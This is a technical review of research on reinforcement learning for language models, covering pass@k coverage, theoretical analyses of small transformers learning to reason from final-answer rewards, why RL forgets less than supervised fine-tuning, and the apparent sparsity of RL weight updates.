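The most recent evidence suggests that both patterns are real. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, whether coverage rose or fell depended on whether the training set contained only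 mathematics or also included 5,000 coding problems.

A higher pass@1024 still doesn't prove the model has learned something new. If training raises a problem's success probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%. The base model could already solve the problem, but too rarely for the test to detect reliably. Likewise, a fall in pass@1024 may mean a solution has become rarer, not that the model has lost it.

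Cheng and colleagues also sampled 16 responses from each model on each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. On one programming question, the base model's responses used three strategies, while the trained model's all used the same one. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 had used. Some of those strategies may have been new, but 16 samples are too few to tell, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing among them.

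Their theory explains how coverage can rise or fall without new strategies. In it, the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training on one prompt changes the choice of strategy on other prompts with similar features. With a vanishingly small KL penalty, training on a fixed set of prompts eventually leaves only the strategies with the most support from similar training prompts, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. Coverage improves if these include a valid but rare strategy, but the model can no longer solve the problem if no valid strategy remains.

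Suppose that training removes every valid strategy on 20% of a benchmark's problems, and that the base model picks a valid strategy more than 0.3% of the time on 95% of the benchmark's problems. If a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer, the base model's pass@1024 will be more than 10 points higher than the trained model's. The proof assumes that features are fixed and that the training prompts' features are mutually perpendicular.

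On this account, a model can lose solutions because it shares parameters across prompts. The counterexample from Huang and colleagues has only one prompt, so it doesn't include this sharing. Their theorem on approximate rounds covers many prompts and guarantees that coverage is preserved on most of them if every round is accurate enough. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same problems with and without resets and compare pass@k at large $k$.

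## A small transformer that learns to reason from final answers alone

The coverage guarantees treat a whole response as a single choice, so they can't explain how a model learns the steps within a response. Ran-Milo and colleagues study a transformer simple enough to analyze token by token. They prove how long training takes and which of several successful ways of reasoning the model learns, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

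### The task

The prompt lists the links of two separate $n$-vertex chains in arbitrary order, then names a starting vertex. The model must find the last vertex of that vertex's chain. With $n = 3$, the prompt might list B→C, X→Y, A→B and Y→Z, followed by A, and the answer is C. The model writes one vertex after another until it writes C or Z. It earns a reward of 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, so guessing succeeds half the time.

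A transformer of fixed depth can't always give the answer immediately, because it performs the same number of rounds of parallel computation however long the chains are. If that were enough for every prompt, constant-depth circuits could solve a class of problems that complexity theorists believe they can't solve. Allowing a fixed number of intermediate steps doesn't help. But this worst-case result shows only that the model fails on at least one prompt. For chains of ten vertices, the proof would guarantee a loss of reward of about $2 \times 10^{-20}$.

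If there is no limit on how many intermediate vertices the model can write, a single layer is enough to bring the reward arbitrarily close to 1. The model can go straight to the end of the correct chain or move back and forth along it until it happens to reach the end, and the reward is the same either way.

### Three numbers that describe the model

The model has one linear attention layer, meaning it applies no softmax to the attention weights. It gives each link in the prompt a weight based on the last vertex it generated. The model adds each link's weight to the logits of the link's two endpoints, and a mask prevents the model from repeating its current vertex.

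Ran-Milo and colleagues start training with only three different weights for links: $\alpha$ for the link that leaves the current vertex, $\beta$ for the link that leads into it, and $\gamma$ for every other link. The prompts assign vertices to chains at random, so all vertices play the same role, and exact gradients preserve this symmetry. These three numbers therefore determine the model's behaviour throughout training.

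Suppose the model is at B. The link B→C adds $\alpha$ to the logit of C, and A→B adds $\beta$ to that of A. The other chain's links give $\gamma$ to X, $2\gamma$ to Y and $\gamma$ to Z. With $e^\alpha = 4$, $e^\beta = 1$ and $e^\gamma = 2$, the model goes forward to C with probability 4/13, back to A with probability 1/13, and to the other chain with probability 8/13. Solving the same equations for every vertex gives the chance of finishing at C:

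| $e^\alpha$ | $e^\beta$ | $e^\gamma$ | Success from B | Success from A | Average steps from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 56% | 51% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 64% | 56% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 97% | 97% | 21 |

Raising $\alpha$ or lowering $\gamma$ helps from either start. Once $\alpha$ is large, a model that starts at A writes B, then C, and stops. In the last row, the model steps back from B ten times as often as it steps forward, but still usually reaches the right end.

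### Why training favours the direct walk

In long chains, most mistakes are long jumps, which land at a vertex at least two places nearer to or farther from the end of its chain. After such a jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $\bar S$ is the success rate of attempts without one, the overall success rate is

$$S = (1-h)\,\bar S + \tfrac12 h.$$

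When the start is near the end of a long chain, $\bar S$ is close to 1, because only a few of the possible wrong moves switch chains without a long jump. The success rate is then about $1 - h/2$, and the model improves mainly by avoiding jumps. Lowering $\gamma$ makes jumps rarer. Raising $\alpha$ and lowering $\beta$ shorten the walk, so the model has fewer chances to jump. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that gradient flow moves all three numbers in these directions, so the probability of a forward step approaches 1.

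Training therefore favors short walks because each step risks a mistake, even though length itself carries no penalty. If the model never left its chain, every walk would eventually earn full reward, and training would not favor direct walks. So the proof assumes that the model starts with a substantial probability of switching chains. It also assumes that the model is initially somewhat more likely to step forward than back.

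### Why short examples are necessary

When the model starts far from the end, it almost always jumps before reaching it, so small changes during training leave its success rate near one half. The gradient vanishes because successful and failed responses contain much the same steps on average. This is a form of the credit-assignment barrier, but it doesn't show up as low reward variance, since variance is highest at a success rate of one half. A filter that drops prompts with uniform rewards would therefore keep these prompts.

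The positive theorem assumes that a share $c$ of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end. All the others must start at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length away. Training then makes every step a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, in time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds for any starting vertex, including ones farther from the end than any in training. A whole walk of up to $n$ steps is reliable only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/n$, which raises the time to order $n^4$.

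The transformer uses the same three numbers at every position, so if it learns to step forward near the end of a chain, it also does so near the beginning. In linear control, by contrast, extrapolation depended on which states training visited.

If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model barely changes. Its distribution over responses stays within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the initial one until at least time $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $n$. The theorem doesn't give a value for $\kappa$, so we can't use it to predict the chain length at which a particular model would stop learning.

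### Experiments on chains and equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained one-layer linear transformers without most of the proof's assumptions. They used REINFORCE with sampled responses, trained both of the layer's matrices, and started from tiny random weights. When training included all starting points, accuracy was 100% on chains of 4 and 8 vertices and 99.3% on chains of 12. The models solved 100% of test examples by a direct walk with 4 vertices, 99.3% with 8, and 94.2% with 12.

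They then trained a model on 12-vertex chains, using only starting points at most four steps from the end. The model solved every test example by a direct walk, including those that needed 11 steps, and did better than the model trained on all starting points. These chains are too short to test the exponential delay properly.

For language models, they used shuffled systems of equations with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. To find the requested variable, a model has to work through a chain of dependencies, and the length of the longest chain sets the difficulty level. They trained two instruction-tuned models with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only the final answer and its format, and tested them on 1,000 problems at the hardest level, 15.

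| Levels in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The answers are 0 or 1, so the models trained only on the hardest problems did about as well as guessing. To test whether more varied training data explained the difference, Ran-Milo and colleagues also compared two mixtures of three levels on Qwen. The model reached 96.8% accuracy after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15.

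Another experiment used a 100-million-parameter model already trained on worked solutions with up to ten arithmetic operations. After further training only on problems with 20 operations, the model solved 43% of such problems at least once in 128 attempts. When the further training instead mixed problems with 10 to 20 operations, it solved 85% of the 20-operation problems by the same measure.

Training only on short examples is enough in the theorem, but in the experiments, language models trained only on very simple problems failed to generalise to the hardest level. This may be because a language model has to keep track of a long calculation as well as know how to take each step.

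As a test of the preference for efficient reasoning, another language model examined 100 correct solutions to problems with a single line of dependencies and judged that 98 traced the dependencies back from the target and then computed forward. This fits the theory, but the base model may already have tended to use that method. The model was also prompted to reason, so the experiment doesn't show a model starting to reason unprompted.

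### Problems of intermediate length

The theorem's gap between short and long examples looks like an artefact of the proof, since training worked in experiments without that gap. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what examples of intermediate length contribute. Its model applies a list of operations to a starting state, and their order matters. The model receives a reward only for the correct final state.

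Beyond a critical problem length, the initial gradient is exponentially small, although supervised fine-tuning on the intermediate states can still succeed. When the training data mixes lengths, the model learns the short problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if each length is at most a constant multiple of the previous one, as with 5, 10, 20 and 40, but if the gaps are large, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Both patterns appeared in models trained to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths.

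Their network uses ordinary softmax attention, but its second layer is frozen and already performs each operation perfectly, so training only has to teach the attention layer which operation comes next. The task also doesn't include the choice between efficient and inefficient methods that Ran-Milo and colleagues study.

### When pretraining already contains the reasoning

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study what reinforcement learning adds when the pretraining data include a few worked solutions. Their task is to multiply $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, equivalent to computing the parity of $d$ bits. A share $p$ of the training responses list every running product, and the rest give only the answer. The model quickly learns the long responses, but answering directly is so hard to learn that its short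 responses remain guesses.

If we always take the model's most likely next token, the first token is usually the first input, because all the long responses begin with it and half the short ones match it by chance. The model then continues if long responses are more common than matching short ones, which means $p > (1-p)/2$, or $p > 1/3$. Below that threshold, it stops after one token and is right half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this threshold for a simplified model and found about the same threshold in transformers.

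Reinforcement learning increases the share of long responses. Long responses are almost always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so each round of training on the model's own correct responses doubles the odds of a long one. If 1% of responses are long at the start, six rounds are enough to pass the threshold. In an experiment with 50 bits and 25% long responses, accuracy was still at chance after pretraining on about ten million examples. GRPO then raised it to 100% after a small number of further examples, and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. However, GRPO could fail if it was started too early in pretraining.

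The proof replaces the transformer with a series of linear models, one for each position, and the reward checks the whole chain of products. Training also worked in experiments where the reward depended only on the final answer. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) goes further and rewards each step of a parity calculation separately. Its simplified transformer then learns all the steps in a single update, without having to work out which step earned the reward.

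### What a proof for a language model would need

All of these proofs simplify the network or fix parts of it to suit a solution that the researchers already know. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies transformers that search trees, sets some parameters to zero because its hand-built solution doesn't need them. For most tasks that developers care about, no one can write down the solution in advance. A proof for such tasks would have to show that useful internal computations form or survive while every layer changes and the gradients are estimated from samples.

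A proof would also need to derive the model's initial abilities from its pretraining data. Ran-Milo and colleagues instead assume a slight preference for stepping forward, and Huang, Wen and colleagues assume that the model can already perform each operation. Finally, it would need a measure of difficulty. In a chain, the distance to the end determines whether an example is short enough to learn from, but no one has a comparable measure for ordinary mathematics or programming problems.

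## How far reinforcement learning moves a language model

A reward for solving equations stays the same if the model gets worse at writing code. Training on a new task can therefore damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several groups have found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. One proposed explanation is that policy gradient has an implicit bias that leads it to the policy closest to the base model among those that solve the new task.

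### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task they tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under many settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

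Reinforcement learning improved the language model on a new task while hardly changing its scores on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but only with large losses on the unrelated benchmarks. Increasing the size of the Qwen2.5 model from 3 billion to 7 and 14 billion parameters didn't remove this trade-off on the chemistry questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to find out what predicts forgetting. This took far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so they built a toy task in which a small network labels handwritten digits. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different policies are perfect. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost.

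The KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. A single curve fitted both kinds of training and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of how much the weights or activations had changed reached an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. On the language models, the curve for KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, supervised training should also cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the base model would produce. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by computing ideal labels, which are always correct but keep the base model's relative probabilities for the correct answers. For example, if the base model gives the two correct labels probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, they appear 75% and 25% of the time in the training data. Supervised training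 on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

### Training on the model's own outputs

The advantage of reinforcement learning could come from training on the model's own outputs or from pushing wrong ones down. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of the outputs | Learns from correct outputs only | Also pushes wrong outputs down |
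|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

REINFORCE and GRPO both preserved older abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did, and moved the model less for the same score. SimPO, which trains a model to prefer one given response over another, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore comes from on-policy data and doesn't require negative examples.

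Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, show the gain on the task it trained on and the average loss on others:

| Training task | Supervised: gain, loss | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
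| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO but still forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages isn't responsible for the low forgetting. Removing the KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

The training responses can come from a slightly older version of the model. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch and ran supervised training on the correct ones, the Qwen models showed little or no forgetting and matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the target task. Generating the responses only once, before training, led to severe forgetting.

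### The projection theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy gradient finds the solution closest to the base model. For a pass-or-fail reward, they describe training as a loop of two steps, called projections. The first step finds the always-correct distribution $q_t$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q_t, \pi_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy. Sampling from the policy and discarding every wrong answer gives this distribution. The second step chooses the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ from $\Pi$, the set of policies the model can represent, to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q_t, \pi_{t+1})$. Under suitable conditions, the loop converges to the always-correct policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model.

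With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy gradient is proportional to the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers, which follow the distribution $q_t$. A policy-gradient step therefore points in the same direction as the first gradient step of the second projection. But the convergence result assumes training completes that projection before computing a new target.

The stated conditions also conflict, because they require every policy in $\Pi$ to give every output a positive probability and also require one of those policies to be always correct, which is impossible if any output is wrong. Allowing policies that only approach perfection in the limit would fix this, but the assumption of complete projections is a more serious problem.

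### A test with two correct answers

The policy in the earlier example starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 on two correct answers and 0.6 on a wrong one. The nearest policy that is always correct puts 0.75 and 0.25 on the two correct answers. If each answer has its own freely adjustable logit, one complete projection reaches that policy and the loop stops.

Policy gradient instead takes one small step towards that target, moving the three logits in the direction $(0.18, 0.06, -0.24)$. The likelier correct answer's logit rises three times as much as the other correct answer's, so its share of the probability on correct answers rises above 75%. The next target is computed from the new policy, so it includes this overshoot and the next step adds to it, whereas with a target fixed at 75%, later steps would correct it. Under gradient flow, as derived earlier, the likelier answer ends up with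 all the probability.

The final distances show how much this matters:

| Training | Final split between the correct answers | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete projections | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Supervised, labels split evenly | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Policy gradient | 1 and 0 | 1.20 |
| Supervised, only the rarer answer as label | 0 and 1 | 2.30 |

Policy gradient ends much closer than supervised training on the rarer answer, but farther away than supervised training on an even split. (The theorem uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0, \pi)$. At 99% accuracy, both give the same order for the first three rows.)

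Shenfeld and colleagues allow incomplete projections, provided that the errors add up to a finite total. Plain policy gradient does not meet this condition when every answer has its own logit. The error in round $t$ is at least the policy's failure rate, which shrinks only about as fast as $1/t$. The total error therefore grows without limit, as the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ does.

Cheng and colleagues report the same behaviour in their model of reasoning strategies. Without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A penalty of any fixed strength preserves the base model's ratios among equally rewarded strategies, but only if training runs long enough for the penalty to take effect. Natural policy gradient with exact values preserves these ratios without a penalty because it follows the mirror-descent path.

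So the theorem doesn't establish that plain policy gradient finds the closest solution. In this example, a weaker claim holds, that policy gradient favours correct answers that were already likely under the base model. The policy above also stays near the minimum divergence early in training. When it reaches 90% accuracy, its divergence from the base model is 0.61, compared with a minimum of 0.55 for that accuracy. Real runs stop well before the limit, so experiments can show small divergences even though the theorem doesn't apply. However, GRPO reduces the variety of a language model's correct solutions, which wouldn't happen if training preserved their relative probabilities.

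### How well divergence explains forgetting

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is empirical, and it's weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their smaller models, tasks and methods. GRPO moved Llama-3.2-1B by a divergence of 70.6 on arithmetic puzzles without any average loss on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions moved the same model by only 61.1 but lowered its average score on other tasks by 26.2 points. The relation can also fail within a single task. On general knowledge, training on the model's own earlier responses produced a smaller divergence than training on another model's responses (39.3 vs. 48.4) but a larger loss (34.6 vs. 28.9 points).

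Training on the model's own earlier responses also tests the ideal-label result. On each prompt, correct responses from the base model are samples from the nearest always-correct policy, so they should make almost perfect labels. They worked well in the toy task, which has only ten labels. A language model has far more possible responses, and Chen and colleagues drew just five per prompt before discarding the wrong ones. The forgetting probably happened because the model fitted those few responses instead of the distribution they came from.

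Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) mattered for its answers. In the base model, 297 of about 576 heads mattered. Of those 297, 52% still mattered after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. Randomly choosing as many heads as mattered in each trained model would give about 46% and 51%, respectively.

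The reinforcement-learning model also retained more of its earlier abilities, although its KL divergence from the base model was larger. This doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the older tasks instead of the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so their comparison, which covers only one model, shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning after supervised training, not of replacing supervised training with it.

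### Models with an old and a new behaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training because it is mode-seeking. With a KL penalty, it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. This mainly penalises outputs that are unlikely under $\pi^*$, so the trained policy can settle on one peak, or mode, of $\pi^*$ and ignore another. Supervised training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi)$, which penalises the policy for missing any part of $\pi^*$. From this difference alone, one would expect reinforcement learning to forget more, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggest.

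They tested this in a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for a new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, the expectation held. By the time each method had mostly learned the new task, supervised training had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. When the policy had a separate curve for each task, supervised training lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because it moved the second curve to the new task and left the first in place. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the second curve started farther from its target.

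Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Suppose a policy shows the old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and the new one with probability $1-\beta$, and already performs both perfectly. If the two behaviours share no outputs, the supervised loss on new examples alone is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta},$$

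which is smallest at $\beta = 0$. Supervised training therefore removes the old behaviour completely. They model reinforcement learning as matching a target that contains the old behaviour with probability $\alpha$, which gives the loss

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

This is smallest when $\beta = \alpha$, so the policy keeps the old behaviour. For overlapping bell curves, they also prove that learning the new task disturbs an already correct old curve by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the curves move apart.

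The comparison gives reinforcement learning an advantage, because its target already includes the old behaviour and the supervised data don't. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the supervised examples showed the old behaviour, the supervised loss would also be smallest at $\beta = \alpha$. If reinforcement learning rewarded only the new behaviour and had no KL penalty, expected reward would be $1-\beta$, which is highest when the old behaviour is gone.

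That last case resembles the experiments without a KL penalty, where language models still forgot little. The two-behaviour model can't explain this, because a language model's old and new tasks usually come with different prompts. Making the new behaviour more likely therefore doesn't directly make the old one less likely, and any forgetting has to come from changes to the shared weights.

Reinforcement learning on one subject does sometimes lower a model's scores on others. When Cheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, many scores on other subjects rose for one model and fell for the other. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's scores on every kind of task outside mathematics. It hurt Qwen's scores less, and on a set of difficult science questions the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the Qwen models trained with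 reinforcement learning.

According to their theory, the teacher matters partly because reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy on the training prompts, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the ones the teacher uses. But the supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which could account for some of the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods, so their comparison is fairer in this respect.

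### Weights that appear not to change

Another measure of how far training moves a model is the share of its weights that change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They count methods that learn from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses as reinforcement learning. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers.

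Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, and average test scores rose slightly. The researchers suggested that so few weights changed mainly because the training data was close to the policy's own outputs.

Rounding turned out to be a large part of the explanation. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change of less than 0.00006 is rounded away. If each step changes a weight by one millionth, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the stored value changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

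Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed just as well, but the sparsity was gone. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate instead, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning changes most weights by amounts too small for 16-bit storage to record.

The share of weights reported as unchanged also depends on how researchers count changes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated any change below 0.00001 as no change, which hides real changes to very small weights. Zhu and colleagues counted every change in the stored value and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, they found 54% unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in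 *Sparsity Curse*, applied the 0.00001 threshold to the same model and found 77%. They also found a supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged, so supervised training doesn't always produce a low figure.

### Where the changes land

Separate runs tend to change the same weights, which rounding alone wouldn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data with different algorithms. In one typical matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

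They explain this in three parts:

- **A limit on each step.** On-policy training changes the policy only slightly at each step, which also limits the change in the weights.
- **The shape of the pretrained network.** Within that limit, the network's structure steers changes away from its principal directions, the singular vectors with the largest singular values.
- **Storage precision.** Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the remaining ones look sparse.

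Zhu and colleagues prove bounds for a single step. The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. If it is at least $\mu$ in the directions of the update, and the step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then the parameters move at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. By standard results on matrices, this limits how much the singular values and principal directions of the weight matrices can change.

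These bounds don't prove that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions. They would hold equally for a supervised step of the same size, and they don't limit the total change over thousands of steps. The limit on KL divergence allows longer steps in directions where the policy is less sensitive, but it doesn't push training towards them. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

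$$|v \cdot \nabla V| \le \sigma\sqrt{v^\top F v},$$

where $V$ is the expected reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The policy gradient is therefore small in exactly those insensitive directions. An optimiser such as Adam can enlarge these components, but the proof doesn't include that.

The evidence for the second part is therefore experimental. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions or altered the singular values, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Visible changes also fell on principal weights, which contribute most to the principal directions, less often than expected by chance. This last finding is hard to interpret because those weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 rounds large weights more coarsely, which can hide small changes.

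Restricting which weights can change is a better test because it doesn't depend on which changes are visible. Training only the principal half of the weights slowed learning the most. Training only the weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, gave results close to full training.

In the rotation test, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. An attention layer multiplies its input by one matrix and later by another, so rotating the first and applying the reverse rotation to the second leaves the output the same. They also reordered the attention heads in one of the two layers. They then compared which weights reinforcement learning changed in this model and in the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two rewritten layers and stayed high in the others.

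The rotation test shows that the locations of the updates depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not only on the function they compute. It doesn't show that training avoids sensitive directions, because under plain gradient descent the rotated network would learn exactly the same functions, with its updates rotated in the same way. Rotation also changes which weights are large, and therefore which changes survive rounding.

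### Whether separate runs move in the same direction

Wu and colleagues reached a different view of how similar separate runs are. They compared two pairs of models, each pair trained from the same starting model, and found that the updates within each pair were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. They conclude that each run follows a different shortcut through the space of possible weights. One of their models, DeepScaleR, was also among the five that Zhu and colleagues compared.

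The measurements are compatible because one concerns which weights change and the other concerns how they change. If one run changes two weights by $(+1, +1)$ and another changes them by $(+1, -1)$, both runs change the same weights, but their updates are perpendicular.

Two training runs can learn the same thing even if their updates are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each update contains the same useful component plus its own random noise, five times as long. In a space with billions of dimensions, the two noise components are almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of the full updates is about $1/26$, or 0.04.

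Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence from merging, which combines the weights of two trained models without further training. On grade-school mathematics problems, every standard method they tried produced a merged model that scored below the average of the two reinforcement-learning models it combined. The same methods scored above the average when merging two supervised models, though these had lower scores to begin with. If the reinforcement-learning runs differed only by harmless noise, averaging their weights should have helped or at least done little damage, so the result suggests that some of the differences matter to how each model solves the problems.
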